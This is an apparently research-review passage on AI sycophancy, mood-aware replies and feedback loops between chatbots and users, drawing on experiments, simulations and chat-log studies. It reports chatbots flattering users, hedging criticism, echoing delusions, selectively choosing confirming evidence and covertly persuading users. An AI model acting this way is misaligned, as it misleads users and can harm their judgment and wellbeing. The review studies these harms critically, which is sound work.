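The first result may have occurred because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see the conflict. If someone has just quarrelled with her sister, a reply that never mentions the sister's side gives her little reason to call. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the participants reported only what they intended to do.

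Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic replies, not only people who are vulnerable or know little about technology. Their experiments compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic replies, but didn't test whether an estimate of the person's mood had made the replies sycophantic.

Separate evidence shows that information about mood makes many models less critical, and that less critical replies make people less willing to repair a conflict. Li and colleagues suggest that the harm could be greater for people who already feel bad, since they may be most open to uncritical validation. This is plausible but untested, and low mood can also make people reject praise they don't believe, which would make flattery less effective. Randomised trials that switch an assistant's memory on and off for real users come closer to testing both effects together.

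### Is it wrong to go easy on someone who is distressed?

Many people would defend the models. A good friend doesn't tell somebody who has been crying all week that the argument was her own fault, because she may be in no state to use the criticism and it might only make her feel worse. It seems odd to call this tact sycophancy in a machine if it is a virtue in people.

As a partial answer, Li and colleagues propose that developers separate the tone of a reply from the judgment in it, so that a model can become gentler without becoming less honest. In this reply to the juror, for example, only the first sentence would change with his mood: "I can see why this felt like justice after what he was like at college. But hiding that you knew him was a serious breach, and you should speak to a lawyer."

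This works well for judgments about facts and about past behaviour. The juror's sadness last week has no bearing on whether he broke the rules. It works less well for advice about the future, where a person's state can be a good reason for a different answer. If the woman is sleeping four hours a night, that is relevant to whether she should take a job with longer hours. A model that ignored her lack of sleep to keep its judgment fixed would give bad advice.

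How the assistant uses the estimated state matters. If it gives the state as a reason ("You mentioned sleeping badly a few weeks ago. Is that still going on? The extra hours would be harder if so"), the user can correct it. In the example, the assistant changed its advice because of the old note but didn't say so. The note may also have influenced how it judged her chances, which have nothing to do with how she slept.

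The objection is stronger when it concerns timing. A person in acute crisis needs help with the crisis first, and an opinion about who started the argument can wait. But delaying a verdict is different from reversing it. A friend who says nothing on the day of the funeral may still speak up a month later, whereas a user whose model tells her she did nothing wrong may act on that answer. The research on therapists also suggests that warnings without guidance can be demoralising, so criticism of a distressed user should probably include something she can do about it.

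Gentle wording can also hide the assistant's judgment. When Li and colleagues added information about mood, the models hedged more in 35 of 49 combinations of model and mood, even after accounting for changes in their verdicts. A grader looking for criticism will find it in "It might have been beneficial to disclose the connection", but a juror looking for reassurance might miss it. To test the proposal fairly, researchers would need to ask users afterwards what the assistant thought of their behaviour.

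### Can models keep the two apart?

There is some evidence that models can disagree with a user and still sound sympathetic. In the mood experiment, replies that disagreed with the user often had a sympathetic tone. A stored mood hardly changed Claude's verdicts, and Claude 4.6 Opus gave in only slightly more often with a profile than without one. But the replies that took no position were the most sympathetic, and they also matched the particular emotions in the user's post least well. In those replies, the models seem to have used general expressions of concern in place of an answer. The results on warmth training suggest that teaching a model a kinder tone, without also rewarding it for keeping its judgments, is likely to change its judgments as well as its tone.

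Telling a model to be careful with personal information helps only partly. Wang and colleagues gave models a user's profile and memories and told them to consider, before answering, whether that information was really necessary. This almost eliminated irrelevant personal details from Claude Haiku 4.5's replies. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 14.9 to 34.0 on a scale where 100 means no drift towards the user's preferences, but the same model had scored 99.8 without any personal information.

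Leaving the profile out seems more promising. *From Preference Data to Personalization* recommends that memory systems hold profiles back when a question calls for factual correction or warranted disagreement. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could detect its own sycophancy by comparing its reply with the one it would have given without context. A developer could combine these ideas by having the assistant first answer from the question alone, then read the notes and adjust the wording. The assistant would have to give the user a reason for any change in substance. None of these studies has tested that procedure with users, and it would require extra computing for every reply.

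This check would have caught the problem with the woman's job question. The first answer would have compared the pay with the hours, the second would have added that there was no harm in waiting, and the assistant would have had to explain the difference. The check would have helped her less if she had mentioned her bad week in the same message as the job. The system can leave out a stored note, but it can't answer her message without reading it, and Claude's results suggest that a model that handles notes well may still change its answer when a user says directly that she is unhappy.

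## How effects build up over many exchanges

A single reply that is slightly too gloomy or too flattering probably does little. But someone who talks to an assistant every day receives thousands of replies, and in a feedback loop each reply also affects the estimate of the user's state that the assistant uses to write the next one. Whether the small effects add up depends mainly on how fast each one fades and how the assistant responds when the user's state changes.

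### A toy model of mood

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Let s be the woman's mood compared with her usual level, so that 0 is normal and −10 is very low. After each turn of a conversation, her mood becomes

s(next) = a·s + b·r

Here a is the share of her mood that carries over to the next turn, r is the tone of the assistant's reply (positive for cheerful, negative for gloomy), and b is how strongly that tone affects her. The tone depends on the assistant's estimate of her mood, which is off by an error e:

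r = k·(s + e)

If k is negative, the assistant counteracts her mood and becomes more cheerful when she seems low. If k is positive, it mirrors her and answers gloom with gloom. Putting the two equations together gives

s(next) = (a + b·k)·s + b·k·e

Suppose first that the estimate is perfect, so e = 0. Each turn then multiplies her mood by a + b·k. The table shows how a mood of −10 changes when a = 0.8 and b = 0.5.

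| Assistant | Factor per turn | Mood after 10 turns | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0.8 | −1.1 | 3.1 turns |
| Counteracts (k = −0.4) | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.4 turns |
| Mirrors (k = 0.3) | 0.95 | −6.0 | 13.5 turns |
| Mirrors strongly (k = 0.5) | 1.05 | −16.3 | none, grows without limit |

The assistant with k = 0.3 never makes her feel worse than she did at the start, but her low mood lasts more than four times as long as it would have without any replies. This is hard to see after one turn, when her mood is −9.5 with k = 0.3 and −10.5 with k = 0.5. These moods would be hard to tell apart with a questionnaire, yet she slowly recovers in the first case and keeps getting worse in the second. The dividing line between recovery and decline is k = 0.4, where the factor is exactly 1.

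Suppose she feels normal, but the assistant always reads her mood as one point lower than it is (e = −1). With k = 0.3, the first reply lowers her mood to −0.15. The next reply starts from there and lowers it a bit more, until her mood eventually settles at −3. At that point, −2.4 carries over from the previous turn, the assistant estimates −4, and its gloomy reply lowers her mood by the other 0.6. The assistant's replies alone have caused the drop. Anyone who compared its estimates with her true mood would find them only one point off and correctly conclude that she was feeling low.

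The same error does no such harm if the assistant counteracts her mood (k = −0.4). She settles at +0.5 because the assistant keeps cheering her up when she doesn't need it. Random errors also matter less than consistent ones. If the mirroring assistant's estimates are typically off by a point but are too high as often as too low, her mood varies around normal by about half a point. In the robot study, GPT-4 tended to mistake the emotion in a story for the storyteller's own, a tendency that could produce a consistent error.

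The model leaves out a great deal, including the limits on real moods and the time between messages, though a night's sleep changes a mood more than a minute does. Its single number for tone is too crude, because a sympathetic reply can acknowledge that someone is sad without being gloomy. The values of a, b and k also stay fixed, whereas Fabes and colleagues argue that a user's 500th exchange is with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one in the 10th. Researchers would have to measure these values in real conversations before the model could predict anything.

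### A belief that feeds itself

Other researchers have modelled beliefs, largely because of reports that long chatbot conversations have left some users convinced of things that are plainly false. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, avoid the unlimited growth of the toy model. They track the log-odds L of a false belief, which is 0 when the user is undecided and positive when the user leans towards the delusion. In the simplest version,

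dL/dt = g·L − c·(exp(L) − exp(−L))

The first term is the feedback, whose strength g combines how much the assistant echoes the user with how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards being undecided, and it grows faster than the feedback as the belief becomes extreme. Any leaning fades if g is below 2c, but above 2c even a slight leaning grows until the two terms balance. With c = 0.5 and g = 2, for example, they balance when the user is about 90% sure.

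In this model, strong outside evidence can change a convinced user's mind. It works less well if the assistant supplies the evidence and picks only facts that agree with the user. The model is theoretical, and nobody has fitted its parameters to data from real people.

### A rational user can spiral too

A love of flattery is part of that explanation, but even a completely rational user may be at risk. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such a user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. She starts out believing there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe, then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In the simulation, vaccines are safe.

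Each round has four steps. The user voices an opinion at random, weighted by her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. It reports one of them. Finally, the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which Aura also uses to estimate a reader's state.

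In some rounds the chatbot is impartial and reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. In the others it is sycophantic and reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Because the user assumes the chatbot is always impartial, each reply in favour of a view multiplies her odds for that view by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). Once she has received 12 more replies for "dangerous" than for "safe", she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which counts as a catastrophic spiral.

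Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but half of the users spiralled with one that was sycophantic in every round. Even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly. A spiral starts when the first few replies happen to favour "dangerous". The user then says "dangerous" more often, which gives the chatbot more occasions to support it. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level, so agreeing with the user did more harm than false information alone.

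One of the two remedies tested in the simulations was to forbid the chatbot from making things up, so that it could only choose between true pieces of evidence. This reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them. An assistant with a memory could make the same kind of selection. If the woman says she is feeling low and the system fetches only its notes about earlier bad weeks, she could conclude that she is nearly always low, even if every note is accurate. The simulations didn't include notes or moods, so this example is an inference from them.

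The other remedy was to warn the user. A warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out from its replies both how sycophantic it is and whether vaccines are safe. Warned users spiralled much less often. Their risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic, but it declined from 60% upwards because constant agreement is easy to notice. With both remedies combined, the rate was still above that of an impartial chatbot from 20% sycophancy. The truthful sycophant misled warned users more than the one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

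Real people may benefit less from a warning than simulated users do. Chandra and colleagues cite the transcripts of two men who kept spiraling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. The paper's claim that an ideal Bayesian sets an upper limit on how well people can resist is less convincing. The unwarned user in the simulation is rational but trusts the chatbot completely, so a stubborn person who barely listens to it would be safer than she is.

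### Three numbers and a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, started from a similar idea and also tested it on people. In their analysis, a user states a hypothesis, picked in proportion to how strongly she believes it, and the chatbot gives her an example that would be typical if that hypothesis were true. She thinks the example comes from the real world and updates her belief. Averaged over all the hypotheses she might state and all the examples she might get, her belief doesn't move:

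average of p(h | old data, new example) = p(h | old data)

Here p(h | old data) is how probable she thinks hypothesis h is after seeing the old data. Individual beliefs can change even when the average doesn't. Suppose everybody starts out giving the right answer a probability of 20%. After many such exchanges, the group is much more confident but knows no more than before. The average is still 20%, but about 20 people in 100 are now almost certain of the right answer, and the other 80 are almost certain of a wrong one.

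In the experiment, 557 people played a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new example. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the example 2-8-14 would show that the guess was wrong, but 8-10-12 would not, because it fits both the guess and the real rule.

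The researchers assigned people to five versions of the chatbot, all based on GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The fifth version, which had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

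The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and random examples worked five times as well. The chatbot's choice of examples was enough to cause this effect, even without praise. But those choices may not have come from a tendency to please. A chatbot running a guessing game may produce an example similar to the last one simply because that is an obvious continuation.

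The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. Also, 16.1% of people who got random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who got confirming ones. This uneven dropout could distort the averages, though it could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points. A bigger limitation is that the result may not carry over to beliefs people care about, since the study took about five minutes and people don't have strong feelings about 2-4-6.

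### When an AI learns from people and people learn from the AI

A feedback loop can also pass through many users. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judge whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.

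The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups as "more sad", probably because people's answers were inconsistent. A network that can't find a reliable pattern in its training data can improve its score by giving the more common answer more often. To check this, the researchers trained the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then classified every group as "more sad". When they trained it on nearly perfect answers with the same small bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

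Next, 50 new people did the task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. They said "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They gave each answer before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they weren't just copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't drift significantly.

Part of the difference came from what people believed about the source. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 11% of the time when a person did. When the researchers had presented that person as an AI, people changed their answer 32% of the time.

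This is the best experimental evidence that a small bias can grow as it passes between people and an AI. But the study covers only one pass through the loop. The second group's answers didn't go back into the network, and different people took part at each stage, so the study doesn't show anyone's bias growing through an AI that had learned from that person. The participants were also judging strangers' faces rather than their own moods.

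Loops can also improve judgement. In another of the experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points over 30 trials, and by an average of 5 in a longer follow-up. The two algorithms influenced people about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

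### Logs of delusional conversations

Dohnány et al. suggest that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's false beliefs in a similar way, a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, so researchers have studied the records of people who have already developed such delusions.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who, according to the users themselves or their families, had suffered psychological harm. Many came from a support group. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample. Most of the chats whose model could be identified were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

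About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, such as a belief in having discovered faster-than-light travel. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy, but this count includes summaries of what the user had just said, which are common in harmless conversations too. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

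The logs contain patterns that resemble a feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. But the romantic messages may not have caused the longer conversations, since people who have become attached to a chatbot will talk to it for longer whatever it writes.

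In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 users to estimate how users and chatbots influence each other. In their model, each delusional message makes further ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. A version in which chatbots influence users fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots only echo users. The table gives the estimated half-lives of this influence and the average effect of all earlier messages on the odds that the next one is delusional, converted from log-odds.

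| Influence | Half-life in turns | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |

These half-lives are short, but new messages can arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded. If every chatbot message were delusional, their combined influence on the user would build up to about 1.7 times that of a single message, and their combined influence on the chatbot itself would build up to about four times.

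The users' delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots, which then mostly kept the delusion going by staying consistent with what they had already written. If that is right, making chatbots less agreeable would solve only part of the problem, because they also need to be able to retract earlier statements. Starting a new conversation might help, unless a stored summary carries the delusion over. Mehta and colleagues didn't test either remedy.

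The method shows that one kind of message tends to precede another, but not that one causes the other. A week of bad sleep, for example, might make a user more delusional and also make them write in a way that draws stranger replies. A sample of 19 people who were harmed also can't show how often such spirals happen, or how many similar conversations ended without harm.

### Other people, boredom and the option to leave

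In most of these models, the user talks to nobody else and never closes the app. Real users have friends, jobs and other things to read, and they get bored, so a fair objection is that most loops would break in practice.

The toy model supports the objection for light users. Suppose only one turn in five includes an assistant reply that mirrors the woman's mood, and the rest of her life has no effect on it. The half-life of a low mood is then 3.7 turns, only slightly longer than the 3.1 turns without an assistant. The constant error of one point, which had pulled her down to −3, now lowers her mood by at most about 0.25.

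Users may need more help to correct a false belief. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, an honest piece of evidence points to the truth only 3/5 of the time. Once the user is convinced of a falsehood and the chatbot supports it every time, it takes on average five honest pieces of evidence to cancel one sycophantic reply. This assumes that the user trusts every source equally. A real user might believe one good doctor over any number of chatbot messages.

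The largest relevant experiment also supports the objection. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that version had shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about the policy.

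The effect didn't clearly grow across the weekly surveys. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them weren't persuaded more. The effect was 0.099 among people who had a suitable conversation in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before. Each nudge may have worn off before the next one, but the researchers made this comparison afterwards and didn't assign people to these groups.

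Some effects last longer. Earlier in the same study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot presented social media favourably came to view it more favourably than those who got a balanced view. The difference was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

The study gives mixed evidence on whether people stop using a covertly persuasive chatbot. Its users said they were less willing to continue with it, but they sent about as many messages as other participants. Velez and colleagues paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so the message counts don't show what people would do if they were free to stop.

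This chatbot also argued against its users, on a topic they rarely raised. A sycophantic assistant agrees with its users, and an assistant that tracks mood can respond to it in almost any personal conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic model, so boredom may offer less protection when the replies are flattering. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), named for its main finding, is closer to this case. It was a three-week randomised study of 1,400 US adults.

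If talking to people starts to feel like more work, users may do it less, and so lose some of the influences that would normally weaken the loop. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice. In the toy model, that would be like going from one reply in five turns to one in every turn. The people most at risk are therefore probably those who already talk to an assistant for much of the day and to few other people. There may be too few of them to noticeably change the average result of a large trial.

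## Trials of people who used chatbots for weeks

Researchers have to follow chatbot users for weeks to find out whether small effects build up in practice. Most of these studies compare one chatbot with another or have no comparison group. A few vary what the chatbot remembers about its user, which comes closer to testing the effect of tracking.

### A month of warmer or colder replies

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to a chatbot, Llama 3.1 70B, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. They used a steering vector, a method Anthropic also used on Claude, to adjust how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. Users can't easily talk the model out of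 this behavior.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five chatbot settings. The coldest chatbot was formal and avoided any relationship, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered their earlier conversations.

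In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the others.

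As a measure of attachment, people rated each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over (*separation distress*). Their ratings were 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. Separation distress rose over the month for everyone, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, while people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. A moderately warm setting had the strongest effects, and the warmest one put some people off.

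Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They found the pattern in 23% of users and estimate that relationship-seeking replies produce it in one extra person out of every 23. The 23% is weak evidence because they sorted people only by whether each rating went up or down, and 25% would land in that group if both directions were coin flips. The one-in-23 estimate is better evidence, though still modest, because it compares randomly assigned versions of the chatbot.

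Relationship-seeking replies improved people's mood by about 2.5 points right after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month. The replies did not measurably improve emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (effect of 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05).

People who talked about emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who talked about policy. This doesn't show that the emotional conversations did harm, because the emotional group's emotional health was about the same as that of a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group's was slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking about feelings may have taken the place of something more beneficial. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the one-conversation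 study and the month-long one. The emotional group also rated their mood before and after every chat, which the policy group did not.

Steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic on standard tests, so the trial can't separate the effects of a friendly tone from those of agreeing with users.

### People noticed the memory, but it changed little

The random assignment to memory is the part of the trial closest to a test of tracking. For half of the participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and the chatbot received the summaries from the second day on. The summaries covered facts about the user, preferences, earlier advice and the user's emotions, so they could easily have included a line like "has been feeling low".

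When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember their earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for people whose chatbot did not. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It did make people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (2.98 points), and it made AI seem slightly more conscious to them (4.53 points).

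How large an effect could the trial have missed? A common rule is that a study will find an effect four times out of five if the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error:

detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The confidence interval for the effect of emotional topics extended about 0.05 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 0.026. The memory comparison split the same people in half, so it should be about as precise. If so, it would usually have detected an effect on emotional health of 0.07 standard deviations or more. Because an effect of that size is small, the null result is much more informative than most in this field.

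It is an average, though, so it could hide larger effects on some users. Half of the people whose chatbot had memory talked about UK policy, and notes on their opinions about taxes probably contained little about how they felt. If memory mattered only in emotional conversations, its effect there would have to be about 0.14 to be equally detectable in the whole sample. The main analysis didn't test whether the effect of memory differed between the two kinds of topic. If memory affected only one user in ten, the effect on those users would have to be about 0.7, which is close to large by the usual convention.

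The trial also compared chatbots with and without memory, so it didn't test tracking against no tracking. Even a chatbot without memory could detect sadness in a message and answer more gently. The summaries mixed emotions with everything else, and nobody instructed the chatbot to estimate the user's mood and act on it. An assistant that did so might have a stronger effect, for better or worse.

Another limitation is the model, Llama 3.1 70B, which was already much smaller than the leading models when the trial ran. Today's assistants are better at finding the relevant detail in long notes. Models also differ widely in how much a stored profile changes their replies, so a null result with one model is weak evidence about others.

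Wellbeing may be hard to change in a month of short chats. Even the steering, which people clearly felt, didn't change it. The safest conclusion is that ordinary memory of past chats, in a model of that generation, has little effect on the average person's wellbeing within four weeks.

Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised to them. A warm tone can apparently make people think a system has learned about them even when it stores nothing.

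### Memory and what people disclose

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment at Google DeepMind, also assigned memory at random. In it, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their previous conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither.

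Most of the results were again null. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but this happened just as much when the chatbot had no personal information about them. Someone who followed only the users whose chatbot had memory might well have concluded that memory was building a bond.

Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The number of pieces of personal information in each conversation rose by about 0.16 a day in the group without personalisation and by about 0.25 a day in the memory group. People's own ratings of how much they disclosed showed no such difference, so they may not have noticed. This matters for feedback loops because more disclosure gives the system more information for its next estimate of the user. But the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the many outcomes tested, and the difference in average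 counts (3.34 against 3.04) just missed statistical significance.

On the first day, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the unpersonalised group, although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. This was probably because it had already been instructed to personalise its replies. Comparing "memory" with "no memory" can therefore partly mean comparing two sets of instructions. This also applies to Kirk and colleagues' trial, since they told the chatbot to use its memory.

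The questionnaire profile had a different effect. After the five days, people in the questionnaire group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the unpersonalised group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a bank of survey answers feels more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a person. They didn't test this explanation. The outcomes mostly concern advice, disclosure and opinions of the chatbot, so they provide little evidence about tracking and mood.

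### Adding a body sensor

The four-week study of the stress chatbot with a smart ring comes closer to comparing a chatbot that tracks more of a user's state with one that tracks less. Thirty of its 60 participants used the version that received summaries of their sleep, heart rate and activity, and the other 30 used a version that remembered only their conversations.

Perceived stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 on a 40-point scale in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The estimated difference over 12 sessions was 2.3 points in favour of the ring, with an interval from 4.8 points in its favour to 0.1 against it, so the result is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none.

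The larger problem is that Shimgekar and colleagues didn't assign people to groups at random. The assignment depended partly on which of two flyers people had answered, one of which offered the chance to try a smart ring. The ring group also started out more stressed, so regression to the mean could have lowered its stress more. The improvement was clearest among women and people with master's degrees, the two subgroups in which the ring users had started out significantly more stressed.

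The ring users also wrote slightly more about their bodies. Words about physical sensations and health made up 1.76% of what they typed, compared with 1.45% in the other group. They may have been paying more attention to their bodies, or they may just have been answering a chatbot that kept mentioning their sleep. Both groups rated their feelings before and after each session, so comparing them doesn't show what effect the ratings had.

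### Chatbots compared with other activities

Other randomised trials test whether using a chatbot affects people, without isolating the effect of what it knows about them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could easily have missed a small effect.

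People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. "Impact" means distance from neutral in either direction, so a person who found Replika very helpful counts the same as one who found it very harmful. Guingrich and Graziano consider the pattern a possible cause for concern, but they couldn't assign people to see a chatbot as humanlike. Someone who likes Replika for other reasons might both see it as humanlike and report a bigger impact.

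The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is larger but has no group without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The trial randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Its best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. The trial didn't vary whether the chatbot kept track of anyone's state.

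*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports at least one clearly positive result. In a six-week randomised trial at several universities, participants who used Flourish, an app built to support wellbeing, improved compared with a control group. For example, their sense of belonging rose while the control group's stayed roughly flat. They used the app about three and a half days a week, although the study required only two. Flourish differs from a general assistant in many ways, so the trial can't establish whether tracking caused the improvement. It does show that a null result from everyday chats shouldn't be generalised to every system that talks to people about their lives.

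### Estimating emotion before and after every talk

PAIR, a research companion built on Claude Opus 4.8, tracks emotion much more explicitly. When a user describes something that has happened, it estimates how positive, how activated and how in control they feel. It then picks a strategy, such as changing the situation or seeing it differently, guides the user through a short conversation, and estimates their emotions again. Each evening it summarises the day's concerns, the user's corrections and its own errors for use in later sessions.

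In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave PAIR to 19 people for two weeks. Users rated their own emotions before and after each of 1,093 sessions and never saw the system's estimates. Its estimates of pleasantness correlated fairly well with users' ratings (0.67, where 1 is perfect), but its estimates of activation correlated only weakly (0.24). The pleasantness estimates didn't reliably improve over the two weeks, despite the system's memory.

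After a conversation, PAIR underestimated how activated people still were by about 1.1 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.1 points before it. It seems to have overestimated how much its guidance had calmed them. An assistant that judged its own advice this way would overrate it and might stop helping too early.

Users' feelings were 0.5 points more pleasant on average after the conversations. Those who started low gained 1.3 points, and those who started high lost 0.1. Activation fell in people who began anxious and rose in those who began dejected. Quan and colleagues interpret this as the companion helping people in different ways according to their needs. They may be right, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern, and the study had no comparison group to rule it out.

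In the interviews, feeling understood had almost nothing to do with how accurate the estimates were. Users felt understood when the companion asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. Nine of the 19 users described adapting to the companion in some way. One woman softened her wording because the system exaggerated her emotions, and another spelled out her feelings because it had underplayed them. Users' opening descriptions of events also got about 3% shorter each day. These are small examples of measurement reactivity in which the system's behaviour altered the data it used for its next estimate.

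*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. In this six-week study, each participant used three versions of a WhatsApp fitness coach in turn, which differed in how much empathy they expressed. All three remembered earlier conversations and regularly asked how people felt, so the study tests the effect of empathy, not tracking. Only 13 of the 33 people who started were included in the analysis.

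Average ratings and step counts didn't differ significantly between versions, and many people couldn't tell them apart. People's intention to follow the advice improved faster with the most empathetic version than with the least empathetic one, but this estimate is uncertain because there were so few participants.

Reported steps rose over the six weeks whichever version of the coach people had. One participant felt "pressured to do something" because the coach would ask again. This suggests that the regular questions might have mattered more than the empathy, but the trial can't show this because everyone got the questions. The coach also kept an outdated note in its memory about someone who had recovered from an ankle injury, even after they told it to stop treating the injury as an obstacle.

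### A year on Character.AI

A month may be too short for some effects to appear, such as people seeing less of their friends. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and did so again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and disclose more to them a year later. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing.

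The links are weak. The standardised path from early use through later use to lower wellbeing is only −0.02 to −0.03, and early use had no significant direct link to later wellbeing. The direction is also uncertain, because later use, time with other people and later wellbeing were all measured in the same survey. People who had lost touch with friends may have become unhappy and turned to the chatbot. The statistical model adjusts for earlier wellbeing but can't adjust for events during the year, such as a breakup or a move to another city.

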